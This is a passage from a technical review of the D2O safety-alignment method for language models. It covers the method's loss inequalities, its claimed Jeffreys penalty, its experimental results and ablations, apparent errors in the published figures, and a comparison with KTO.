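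The inequality also affects training directly if the margins come from the current policy's implicit rewards. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is one minus the pairwise probability, and the average of these weights determines how hard it pushes against the rejected answer. D2O's weight is one minus the distributional probability. D2O therefore pushes less hard against the rejected answer than DPO would with the same policy and samples when the inequality in Theorem 1 holds, and harder when it is reversed. With margins of 1 and 6, D2O's weight is 0.029 and DPO's average weight is 0.136. With margins of −6 and −1, the weights are 0.971 and 0.864.

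### The inequality that always holds

The losses are easier to compare because both methods minimise the negative logarithm of a sigmoid, $f(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. The second derivative of $f$ is $\sigma(m)(1 - \sigma(m))$, which is always positive, so $f$ is convex and Jensen's inequality applies whatever the sign of the margins.

Let $a$ be the implicit reward of a self-sample and $b$ that of a rejected answer. With $\alpha = \beta$ and a common reference model, averaging over more of the answers before applying $f$ can only lower the loss:

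$$f\big(\bar a - \bar b\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_b\big[f(\bar a - b)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[f(a - b)\big]$$

The bars denote averages over the same samples. The left term is a fully distributional loss, which averages the self-samples and the rejected answers first. D2O is in the middle because it averages the self-samples but keeps each rejected answer separate. The right term is the average DPO loss over all pairs.

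For example, suppose two self-samples have implicit rewards of 2 and 0, and two rejected answers have rewards of 1 and −1. The fully distributional loss is $f(1)$, or 0.313. D2O's loss is the average of $f(0)$ and $f(2)$, or 0.410. The four DPO pairs have margins of 1, 3, −1 and 1, and their average loss is 0.497.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the order stays the same, but the loss on the right is no longer DPO's.

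Theorem 1 can be repaired in the same way. The average of several logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the two ends of the chain give

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m]\big) \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]\Big)$$

The distributional probability is always at least the *geometric* mean of the pairwise probabilities. For the counterexample to the theorem, with margins of −6 and −1, the geometric mean is 0.026 and the distributional probability is 0.029.

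In an appendix, Duan and colleagues correctly call the average pairwise loss "an upper bound" of the D2O loss, and they train a model on it for comparison. In the main text, however, they describe DPO trained on self-samples as "exactly the lower bound" in Theorem 1. That bound is an arithmetic mean of probabilities, whereas DPO's loss corresponds to their geometric mean, which is lower still unless all the probabilities are equal.

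They also treat D2O's better results in this comparison as empirical support for the theorem. But the theorem compares two numbers for one policy, while the experiment compares two policies trained differently, so either experimental result would be compatible with either direction of the inequality.

### How the number of self-samples changes the loss

With one self-sample, D2O is DPO with that sample in the preferred position. Adding more self-samples never raises the expected loss for a fixed policy. Leaving out each of $K + 1$ samples in turn gives $K + 1$ sets of $K$ samples, and the average reward over all the samples equals the average of these sets' average rewards. By convexity, the loss on the full set is no higher than the average loss on the smaller sets, each of which has the same expected loss as any other set of $K$ samples.

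This argument assumes the samples are interchangeable. In the main experiments, each of the 11 samples came from a different instruction, so the result applies to choosing $K$ of them at random, but not necessarily to adding instructions in a particular order.

The table shows the expected loss for a prompt with one rejected answer, when 90% of possible self-samples have a margin of +3 against it and 10% have a margin of −3.

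| Self-samples, K | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.349 |
| 2 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.120 |
| 11 | 0.100 |
| Unlimited | 0.087 |

In this case, going from one sample to 11 covers about 95% of the distance to the limit, so adding many more would barely change the loss. The share depends on the spread of the margins. If the margins are close together, the distance left after $K$ samples is proportional to $1/K$, so 11 samples cover about 91% of the full distance.

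A finite number of samples therefore overestimates the loss that unlimited samples would give. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) addresses the same problem in a version of DPO that compares groups of answers. The sigmoid makes it difficult to get an unbiased estimate from a small batch, so the paper uses a biased one whose variance falls roughly as $1/k$ for $k$ samples. A group version of IPO is simple to correct because its loss is squared. The square of a noisy average is too high by the variance of that average, which can be estimated from the samples and subtracted. The corrected estimate was more accurate with few samples, but the difference became small with more.

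More samples also reduce accidental differences between accepted and rejected answers. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that bias in an attribute such as length falls as the number of accepted and rejected answers per prompt grows, assuming independent samples and a model flexible enough to represent the true distribution. D2O gets only part of this benefit because each loss contains just one rejected answer. Averaging also cannot remove a trait that all the self-samples share. If every instruction makes Alpaca wordier, for example, the average of 11 answers will be wordy too.

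Averaging also makes training curves harder to compare. Duan and colleagues cite D2O's smoother loss curve as evidence that it trains more stably than DPO. Some of that smoothness comes from the averaging itself, because an average of 11 log-ratios usually varies less from batch to batch than a single one, even if the policy is the same.

### One badly ranked answer among ten

The gap between the average pairwise loss and D2O's loss depends on how much the margins vary. When they are close to their mean $\bar m$, the gap is approximately

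$$\mathbb{E}[f(m)] - f(\bar m) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(m)\;\sigma(\bar m)\big(1 - \sigma(\bar m)\big)$$

This replaces the curve with a parabola around the mean. The curvature $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$ is at most one quarter, so the true gap is at most one eighth of the variance.

For example, a prompt might have ten self-samples, nine with a margin of +3 and one bad answer with a margin of −3. The mean margin is 2.4, so D2O's loss is $f(2.4)$, or 0.087, while the average pairwise loss is 0.349. The true gap is 0.262, but the approximation gives only 0.124 because it uses the curvature at 2.4, where the curve is fairly flat, and misses the greater curvature near zero, between the bad answer's margin and the mean. With margins of +0.3 and −0.3 instead, the gap and its estimate would both be about 0.004. The estimate is therefore accurate early in training, when all margins are near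 zero, but stops being accurate once some answers' margins have moved far from the rest.

The weights show where the difference comes from.

| | Weight on each of the nine | Weight on the badly ranked one | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on ten pairs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |
| D2O | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10% |

DPO concentrates on the answer that the policy ranks below the rejected one, whereas D2O hardly reacts to it. The same weak reaction smooths out noise if that unlabelled answer is harmful, and neglects a hard case if it is a good refusal that the policy is forgetting.

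### What a low D2O loss guarantees

D2O's loss is a lower bound on the average pairwise loss, so a low pairwise loss guarantees a low D2O loss, but reducing D2O's loss doesn't necessarily reduce the pairwise loss. Training on an upper bound would be safer for someone who cares about individual pairs, and some methods for unpaired answers use an upper bound on DPO's loss.

A low average pairwise loss limits how many pairs can be ranked wrongly or tied. A pair whose margin is zero or negative has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.693, so with an average loss of 0.087, at most 13% of pairs can have such a margin. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives a related result for the policy's actual probabilities. If the reference model is at least as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one, and the DPO loss on that pair is 0.6 or less, the trained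 policy is more likely to give the preferred answer than the rejected one.

D2O's loss can stay the same even when the policy ranks many more self-samples wrongly. Suppose 60% of the self-samples have a margin of +6 and the other 40% have a margin of −3, meaning the policy ranks them below the rejected answer. The mean is again 2.4, so D2O's loss is again 0.087, but the average pairwise loss is 1.22, well above the 0.693 of an untrained policy.

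This is only a defect if the badly ranked samples are good answers, but the pairwise loss is still worth tracking. D2O already computes the log-ratio of every self-sample, so a developer could record the average pairwise loss with almost no extra computation. A growing gap between the pairwise and distributional losses would suggest that the policy treats some self-samples very differently from others, and the developer could then read those samples.

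The inequality in Theorem 1 has the same limitation even when it is true. D2O raises the larger of the two probabilities, but the average win rate may not rise with it.

### The claimed Jeffreys penalty

Theorem 1 contains another claim, that D2O implicitly penalises the *Jeffreys divergence* between the policy and the reference model. This is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

$$D_J = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

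The two directions of the KL divergence penalise different changes. The *reverse* KL used in RLHF, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is large when the policy has almost stopped giving answers that the reference model gives often. Penalising both would plausibly protect against catastrophic unlearning.

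Duan and colleagues base the claim on using the reverse KL for the self-samples and the forward KL for the rejected answers. But as the discussion of D2O's loss showed, the forward KL gives a reward of the form $c - \alpha\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ rather than a log-ratio. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to a family of divergences, also links the logarithm to the reverse KL. According to that paper, $\log Z(x)$ cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula for the reverse KL but not for other divergences.

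The difference is large for answers that training has nearly removed. The table shows how far an answer's reward must be below that of an answer with unchanged probability for the best policy to make the lower-reward answer less likely by a given amount. Both coefficients are 0.1.

| Policy's probability ÷ reference model's | Reverse KL only | Forward KL only | Both (Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|
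| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 9.90 | 10.36 |

With a true Jeffreys penalty, making an answer 100 times less likely would be worthwhile only if its reward were more than 10 points lower. D2O uses the log-ratio for rejected answers, as in the reverse-KL column, so it does not penalize removing them as strongly.

The Jeffreys divergence does appear in D2O in one special case, but with the opposite sign. Suppose $\alpha = \beta$, the self-samples come from the current policy, and the rejected answers have the same distribution as the reference model's own answers. The margin is then

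$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta\, D_J$$

D2O is designed to increase the margin, and therefore to maximise the divergence. This makes sense for a loss meant to separate the policy from the rejected answers, whereas a penalty for drifting would keep the divergence small.

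One half of the claim is partly right, because the self-sample term reduces a forward KL. However, this is the KL from the source of the samples, which in the main experiments was mostly the instructed Alpaca rather than the reference model. The loss does not penalize the reverse KL.

The paper also describes the effects of the two divergences inconsistently. In the main text, Duan and colleagues attribute exploitation (keeping to what already works) to the reverse KL and exploration to the forward KL, but in the appendix they swap these roles. They still use the penalty to explain why D2O's refusals are friendlier and more informative than DPO's. The instructions are a simpler explanation, since one of them is to use the tone of a caring friend.

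### What changed between the versions

Duan and colleagues posted the first version on 6 March 2024 and the revision on 30 September. The first abstract mentioned the Jeffreys penalty and included a claim about convergence. The revised abstract replaces both with the upper bound, which had appeared only in the body of the first version.

The explanation of D2O's benefits changed too. In the first introduction, Duan and colleagues wrote that the Jeffreys penalty "better constrains the deviation from the original policy and encourages exploration". In the revised one, they attribute the same benefits to the upper bound. But an inequality between two probabilities for the same policy doesn't limit how far training will move that policy. The closest thing to support for their claim is that D2O pushes less strongly against rejected answers when most margins are positive. This could slow the drift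 from the original policy, but it also slows the removal of harmful answers.

The convergence claim was that D2O's loss approaches the loss with good answers in place of the self-samples. With $\gamma$ again the share of good self-samples, and $A$ and $B$ the average log-ratios of good and rejected answers, the two losses satisfy

$$\big|f\big(\gamma(A - B)\big) - f(A - B)\big| \;\le\; (1 - \gamma)\,|A - B|$$

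Duan and colleagues justify this inequality by noting that the sigmoid is concave above zero. They argue that $A - B$ is generally positive because training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. However, good answers can also become less likely during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. The inequality still holds, because the slope of $f$ is never steeper than 1, whatever the sign of the margin.

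However, the two losses can be close even when the samples are no better. Suppose 60% of the self-samples are good. When the margin $A - B$ is 1, the losses are 0.437 and 0.313. When it is 10, they are 0.0025 and 0.00005. Both losses approach zero as the margin grows, although 40% of the self-samples are still bad.

The proof assumes that $\gamma$ rises because the self-samples come from the policy as it learns. In the experiments, the original model generated most of them before training began, so their quality could hardly change.

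## Does the distributional method work better, and which part of it does the work?

In 2024 experiments by Duan and colleagues, D2O ended with a lower harmfulness score than DPO on all three models, though one model barely changed. They tested the method's components separately on only one model, where most of the advantage came from self-samples written under safety instructions. Averaging the self-samples inside the loss seems to have contributed too, but apparent errors in the published figures and a lack of repeat runs make it hard to tell how much.

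### Models, prompts and scores

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B, Qwen2 1.5B and Phi-3-mini. They first taught Qwen2 to follow instructions, using Alpaca's training data. Microsoft had already trained Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Most methods used one pair of answers for each of the 14,016 PKU-SafeRLHF training prompts, and the test set contained another 1,582 prompts from the same dataset.

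Four reward models scored the answers.

| Score | Reward model behind it | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 7B model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels | Lower |
| Helpfulness | 7B model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's choices of the better answer | Higher |
| General reward 1 | 304M model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on several preference datasets | Higher |
| General reward 2 | ArmoRM, an 8B model then in the top five of a reward-model leaderboard | Higher |

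GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. It scored both answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the trained model scored higher, so ties don't count as wins. One version of D2O won only 21.81% of its comparisons with its starting model, Alpaca, but 80.22% of its answers were at least as good as Alpaca's, so it tied in about 58% and lost in about 20%. A win rate below 50% therefore doesn't mean that training made the model worse.

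The last measure, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, used here to check whether safety training damages a model's other abilities.

### Results on Alpaca

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | General reward 1 | General reward 2 | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | 2.08 | – | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | −2.73 | 2.09 | 20.13 | 38.63 |
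| Supervised, human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | −2.39 | 2.04 | 35.08 | 33.20 |
| DPO | −1.02 | −13.39 | −1.97 | 2.14 | 32.43 | 38.61 |
| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | −1.49 | 2.25 | 40.20 | 37.76 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 2.24 | 61.82 | 38.66 |

D2O has the lowest harmfulness score and the highest win rate. It beats even DPO trained on the full dataset, which used about 21 times as many human-labelled pairs. D2O's lead is much smaller on general reward 1 and disappears on general reward 2.

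The average harmfulness score doesn't show how many dangerous answers remain. Duan and colleagues also plotted the distribution of harmlessness scores after training. DPO's answers formed two groups, one near the average for the rejected answers, while D2O's formed a single, narrower peak. This suggests that D2O, which is meant to remove bad answers, improved more than just the typical answer. But they don't report what share of answers were still harmful.

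The sample answers also show how DPO and D2O differ. When a user asked what would be easy to steal from a large shop, DPO suggested groceries and makeup, while D2O suggested borrowing or renting instead. D2O also refused to name the most obscene word, though that request arguably deserves an answer.

Helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge is a considerable drop. Part of the drop may come from refusals that a developer would want. Supervised training on the *rejected* answers raised helpfulness to −10.72 and harmfulness to 2.77, so complying with harmful requests seems to raise the helpfulness score. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and doesn't measure whether D2O became vaguer or more reluctant when answering ordinary questions.

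In the Alpaca comparison, SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, scored −2.98 for helpfulness. Every other method scored between −13.53 and −10.43. Duan and colleagues note that SimPO was the most helpful but do not explain why the gap is so large.

### Qwen2 and Phi-3

| Training | Qwen2 harmfulness | Qwen2 win rate | Phi-3 harmfulness | Phi-3 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.61 | – | −14.93 | – |
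| Supervised, human-preferred answers | 2.40 | 25.60 | 0.96 | 2.09 |
| Supervised, instructed self-samples | −0.71 | 31.98 | −15.50 | 6.51 |
| DPO | 4.30 | 15.32 | −14.64 | 4.36 |
| SimPO | 3.60 | 16.67 | −13.45 | 6.83 |
| D2O | −3.81 | 38.27 | −15.13 | 4.93 |

D2O's clearest win was on Qwen2. It reduced harmfulness by 9.42 points, compared with 1.31 for DPO, while helpfulness fell only from −1.18 to −1.47. But supervised training on the instructed self-samples reduced harmfulness by about two thirds as much as D2O, without using any rejected answers.

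On Phi-3, D2O lowered harmfulness by only 0.20. Supervised training on the instructed samples did better than D2O on helpfulness, harmfulness, win rate and both general rewards, and scored lower only on MMLU (71.33, against 71.72 for D2O). Phi-3 was probably already unlikely to give the rejected answers, which would leave D2O little to remove. Duan and colleagues attribute the small gain to Phi-3's earlier training and say that D2O still outperforms the other variants of DPO, but SimPO had a higher win rate.

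The worst result on Phi-3 came from training the model to imitate the human-preferred answers, which raised harmfulness by almost 16 points. This is stronger evidence against training on those answers than anything in the Alpaca results. When the starting model is already safer than the people or models who wrote the approved answers, imitating those answers can undo much of its safety training.

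Duan and colleagues also report these changes as percentages, which are misleading. D2O's improvement on Alpaca is given as 414% and its larger absolute improvement on Qwen2 as 168%, because Alpaca's starting score is closer to zero.

Another experiment on Phi-3 replaced the ordinary self-samples with ones that the model had corrected and GPT-4o had checked. Harmfulness hardly changed, falling from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Better positive examples can therefore still improve a model, even when its own samples are already fairly safe.

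### The human study

Two college students rated the answers that Alpaca, D2O, and DPO trained on the full dataset gave to 200 test prompts. They scored each answer from 1 to 3 for harmlessness and helpfulness, without knowing which model had written it. D2O did best on harmlessness and about as well as DPO on helpfulness. The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

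The study supports the automatic scores only weakly. Duan and colleagues say the work took roughly two and a half hours, or 15 seconds per answer for both ratings. They acknowledge that two raters with similar backgrounds may share biases. They also say they applied an unspecified "harmlessness processing technique" to the text before showing it to the students, which may have hidden some of the harm the students were meant to rate. None of the three models isolates the effect of averaging, so the study can show that D2O produced safer answers but not why.

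### Instructed samples or averaging?

Most of the evidence about D2O's separate parts comes from Alpaca. The table groups the relevant runs by the answers the model moved towards and those it moved away from.

| Move towards | Move away from | Loss | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rejected answers | Negative-only | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32 |
| Human-preferred answers | Rejected answers | DPO | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43 |
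| Instructed self-samples | Nothing | Supervised | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71 |
| Instructed self-samples | Rejected answers | DPO | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 |
| Instructed self-samples | Rejected answers | Average of pairwise losses | −3.39 | −13.39 | 58.72 |
| Instructed self-samples | Rejected answers | D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 |
| Uninstructed self-samples | Rejected answers | D2O | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81 |

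The human-preferred answers contributed almost nothing to DPO. Training it only against the rejected answers changed harmfulness from −1.02 to −0.91 and slightly raised the win rate. This supports Duan and colleagues' decision to leave out the preferred answers.

Replacing them with instructed self-samples made a much bigger difference, taking DPO from −1.02 to −2.97 and raising its win rate by 20 percentage points. However, the swap changed three things at once, since Alpaca wrote the new answers itself, did so under safety instructions, and produced 11 per prompt instead of one. The experiments with different values of $K$ help to separate these effects because they include a run with a single instructed sample per prompt. D2O with one sample is DPO, and in that run its harmfulness was already better than that of DPO with human-preferred answers.

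The instructions make the self-samples useful for safety. Without the instructions, D2O hardly improved on Alpaca and did worse than training with no self-samples, by 1.09 to −0.91. The uninstructed samples preserved more helpfulness, however, at −12.45 compared with −13.49. The self-samples therefore preserve the model's existing behaviour, as Duan and colleagues intended, but that includes the behaviour they wanted to remove.

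Duan and colleagues compare D2O with DPO on the same samples to measure what averaging adds. D2O improves harmfulness by another 1.30 points and the win rate by 9.4, but lowers helpfulness by 1.29. By this comparison, averaging accounts for about 40% of D2O's lead over ordinary DPO on harmfulness.

They also trained a model, D2O(UB), on the average pairwise loss, which is the upper bound on D2O's loss. Compared with D2O(UB), averaging inside the sigmoid improves harmfulness by 0.88 and the win rate by 3.1, and raises helpfulness slightly. The share of D2O's lead over ordinary DPO that comes from averaging inside the sigmoid drops to about 27%.

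These two comparisons should give almost the same result. The average of 11 pairwise losses is the DPO loss on 11 pairs, so the two control runs minimise the same loss, apart from coefficients and training schedule. Yet they differ by 0.42 in harmfulness, 6.3 points in win rate and 1.51 in helpfulness. D2O(UB) processes all of a prompt's samples together, and D2O made one pass through the data where DPO made three, which may explain some of the difference. If such details matter this much, the gap between D2O and either control is not due only to where the averaging happens.

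The averaging was not tested separately on the other two models, because neither has a run of DPO on instructed self-samples. D2O's large lead over DPO on Qwen2 therefore combines the effect of better samples with any effect of the distributional loss.

### Do the human rejections matter?

Duan and colleagues argue that human-labelled negative answers are especially valuable because DPO with human-rejected answers and instructed self-samples beat DPO without human labels. In the version without human labels, Alpaca wrote two answers per prompt and GPT-3.5 chose the less harmful one. It scored −0.73 for harmfulness with a win rate of 45.45%, while the version with human rejections scored −2.97 with a win rate of 52.40%.

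The comparison is confounded because the first version also lacks the instructed samples and has far fewer answers to learn from. A fair test would keep the 11 instructed samples and change only the source of the rejected answers. Better evidence that rejections matter comes from comparing supervised training on the instructed samples (−1.44) with DPO on the same samples plus human-rejected answers (−2.97). This still doesn't show whether humans need to label the negative answers or an automatic classifier could have picked them.

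### More samples and fresher samples

Duan and colleagues varied the number of self-samples, $K$. With few samples, D2O achieved low harmfulness but lost a lot of helpfulness. Results improved as $K$ grew and were best at $K = 9$, where D2O beat DPO on the full dataset in both harmfulness and helpfulness. The main experiments use $K = 11$.

This fits the earlier calculation that a few samples give most of the benefit of averaging, but it doesn't prove that averaging is responsible. A larger $K$ also gives the model more text to learn from, probably generated from a wider range of instructions. The samples were not especially varied, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of overlap between texts) of 30.44, compared with about 21 for the human data, though having many answers to the same prompt naturally raises the score.

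Generating new answers during training made almost no difference.

| Sampling during training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80 |
| At steps that are powers of two | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 |
| Every 32 steps | −4.20 | −13.36 | 59.68 |

This isn't a strong test of fresh samples, because so few of them entered the training data. They were also added too late to matter much. Harmfulness fell by 5.63 points over D2O's 438-step run, and 4.9 of those points came in the first quarter, which ended near step 110. Sampling didn't begin until step 200, so most of the reduction came from training on Alpaca's prepared answers.

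### How much do the results vary between runs?

Duan and colleagues do not report repeat runs with different random seeds, so there is no direct way to tell which differences would survive a rerun. The size of the test set gives a rough guide. If GPT-4 judged all 1,582 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the win rates are also treated as independent, D2O's 3.1-point lead over D2O(UB) is somewhat less than two standard errors of the difference, while its 9.4-point lead over DPO on the same samples is well beyond two. These estimates account for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in training.

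The runs with the three sampling schedules are nearly repeats, since they differ in only a tiny part of the data. Their harmfulness scores are within 0.07 of each other, which suggests that D2O is quite stable. But the runs may have shared a random seed, in which case they would have been identical for the first 200 steps.

Another experiment, however, suggests that chance alone may produce differences as large as the 0.88 attributed to averaging. Duan and colleagues updated the reference models every 100 steps, using a moving average with a reported constant of 0.992. If, as is usual, this is the share of the old weights kept at each update, four updates would move the reference only about 3% of the way towards the policy. The reference affects only the size of D2O's updates, not their direction, so the results should hardly change. But updating the reference for the rejected answer changed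 harmfulness from −4.27 to −3.90 and helpfulness from −13.17 to −12.43. Updating both references took harmfulness to −3.39, a change of 0.88.

The run with two updated references has the same reported scores as D2O(UB), which uses a different loss. Both have a harmfulness score of −3.39, a helpfulness score of −13.39 and a general reward of −1.40. Two runs are very unlikely to match to two decimals on all three scores, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. If the D2O(UB) figures are the copied ones, the most direct evidence for averaging inside the sigmoid is missing.

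Other figures look wrong too. IPO's MMLU score on Qwen2 is 38.53, the same as its score on Alpaca and more than 12 points below every other method's score on Qwen2. D2O's harmfulness with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.15$ is listed as +6.16, although the text says that raising $\beta$ made the model less harmful. A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy.

With the sign corrected, harmfulness is −6.22 at $\beta = 0.05$, −4.27 at 0.1 and −6.16 at 0.15, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1. Oddly, the score at 0.1 is about two points worse than the scores on either side. With $\beta = 0.15$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05 or 0.15, harmfulness is about −2.25, so small changes in the coefficients move the score by up to four points. Duan and colleagues also write that changing $\alpha$ made the model more helpful, but the helpfulness scores for those runs are lower, at about −14.5. They chose 0.1 for both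 coefficients because it gave the best general reward.

DPO may have been at a disadvantage here. Its harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.06 to −1.02 as $\beta$ decreased from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1, the lowest value reported for it, and a lower $\beta$ might have reduced harmfulness further.

### How fair is the comparison?

The harmfulness scorer was trained on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, which also determine which answers D2O trains against. D2O could therefore lower its harmfulness score partly by avoiding features specific to this dataset. The scorer was right on only 70.44% of its own test data. General reward 1 is meant to be more independent, but Duan and colleagues say its training data also include the Beaver dataset, which is apparently from the same family as PKU-SafeRLHF. The GPT-4 comparisons and human ratings don't have this problem, and they also favour D2O.

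D2O also processed more answers during training than DPO, about 168,000 to 84,000, because it used 12 answers per prompt instead of two, though it made fewer passes through the data. Duan and colleagues say that D2O reduced harmfulness five times as much as DPO in the first quarter of training. That is impressive even if D2O processed twice as much text, but the comparison leaves out the computation used to generate the self-samples beforehand.

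Supervised training used a learning rate 100 times that of DPO and D2O. This may explain why it cut Alpaca's MMLU score to 33.20 with human-preferred answers and 27.03 with instructed samples. Random guessing gives about 25. Duan and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence against training on only one kind of answer. On Qwen2 and Phi-3, however, supervised training on instructed samples reduced MMLU by less than 0.6 points.

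The *catastrophic unlearning* that D2O is supposed to prevent doesn't appear in these results. Duan and colleagues say that gradient ascent showed it on Alpaca, but the model's MMLU score was 38.63, compared with 38.61 before training, and its other scores hardly moved. Their version of gradient ascent also trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, to keep the model from collapsing. A more natural reading is that gradient ascent had too little effect. The model trained with the negative-only loss didn't collapse either, since its general reward 1 improved from −2.77 to −2.03. Zhang and colleagues did see such collapse on TOFU, so it can happen, but these experiments don't show that D2O protects against it.

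### Stated limitations and later work

Duan and colleagues list several limitations of the method, including the computation needed for self-samples, the loss of helpfulness and the unexamined noise in the rejected answers. They also say that it depends on instructions and the model's ability to follow them, which may limit what a 7B model can achieve. They had not yet applied the distributional idea to RLHF. Their ethics statement warns that strict safety training can suppress legitimate answers, but they report no test for this on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

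Searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found no paper that reruns D2O or uses it as a baseline, though a few searches could easily miss one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites D2O. Cheng cites D2O as evidence that knowing what to avoid can be enough, but the results on Alpaca don't support that strong a claim. Training against the rejected answers alone achieved about 40% of D2O's reduction in harmfulness, and adding self-samples without instructions removed almost all of that reduction.

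*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) has the kind of tests that D2O lacks. It measures unnecessary refusals with XSTest, and resistance to attacks with HarmBench and multi-turn conversations. The methods it compares include supervised fine-tuning, DPO and NPO, but not D2O.

Duan and colleagues published a software archive with their paper, and a rerun would take little compute. Each training run took about an hour and a half on eight A100 GPUs, except for DPO on the full dataset.

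## How do other methods use rejected answers that have no preferred partner?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) train on separate approved and rejected answers, so they don't need comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Under certain conditions, KTO puts the same quantity inside the sigmoid as D2O. With only rejected answers, however, nothing in KTO or BCO pulls the model towards better ones. Another method, based on probabilistic inference, can also learn from rejected answers alone. It explicitly pulls the model towards the reference model, and its theory explains how strong that pull must be.

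### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs one answer per prompt and a label marking it as desirable or undesirable. Its reward $r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, which appears in the loss instead. The loss for an undesirable answer $y$ is

$$\lambda_U\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y))\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

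For a desirable answer, the difference inside the sigmoid changes sign and $\lambda_D$ replaces $\lambda_U$. These two constants set the weight given to desirable and undesirable answers, respectively.

The form of the loss comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky outcomes. It holds that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, react less to each further dollar as they move away from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat an answer's log-ratio as the outcome and use the KL divergence $z_0$, the average log-ratio over everything the policy might write, as the reference point. They replaced the original value function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable, with a sigmoid. They also accept that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value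 money, so the theory is better read as a source of ideas for the loss than as evidence for it.

KTO's default settings do not make the model loss-averse, because both constants are 1. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, though they suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic text. Their recommendation for most tasks conflicts with Cheng's argument that KTO's loss-averse weighting recognises that rejections carry more information than approvals.

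KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. KTO also works without paired answers. When the researchers kept only one answer per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which removed 72% of the data, the KTO model's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full set. The 90% intervals are nearly four points either side, so this difference doesn't show that KTO is better than DPO. Later work has used KTO for other goals, such as improving factual accuracy in reasoning models (*MR-Align*, 2025).

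In another experiment, they discarded 90% of the desirable answers, leaving ten undesirable answers for each desirable one, and KTO still beat DPO. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, which gave the remaining desirable answers about 57% of the total weight, so the setup was not close to training on rejections alone.

### Where KTO and D2O coincide

The comparison in this part follows from the two loss functions rather than from a statement in either paper. Suppose D2O uses one reference model, sets $\alpha = \beta$ and draws many self-samples from the current policy. The average log-ratio of the self-samples is then the KL divergence, and D2O's margin becomes

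$$m = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, r_\theta(x, y_l) = \beta\,\big(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

KTO puts the same expression inside its sigmoid for an undesirable answer. Both methods therefore measure whether training has made the rejected answer less likely relative to the policy's typical answer.

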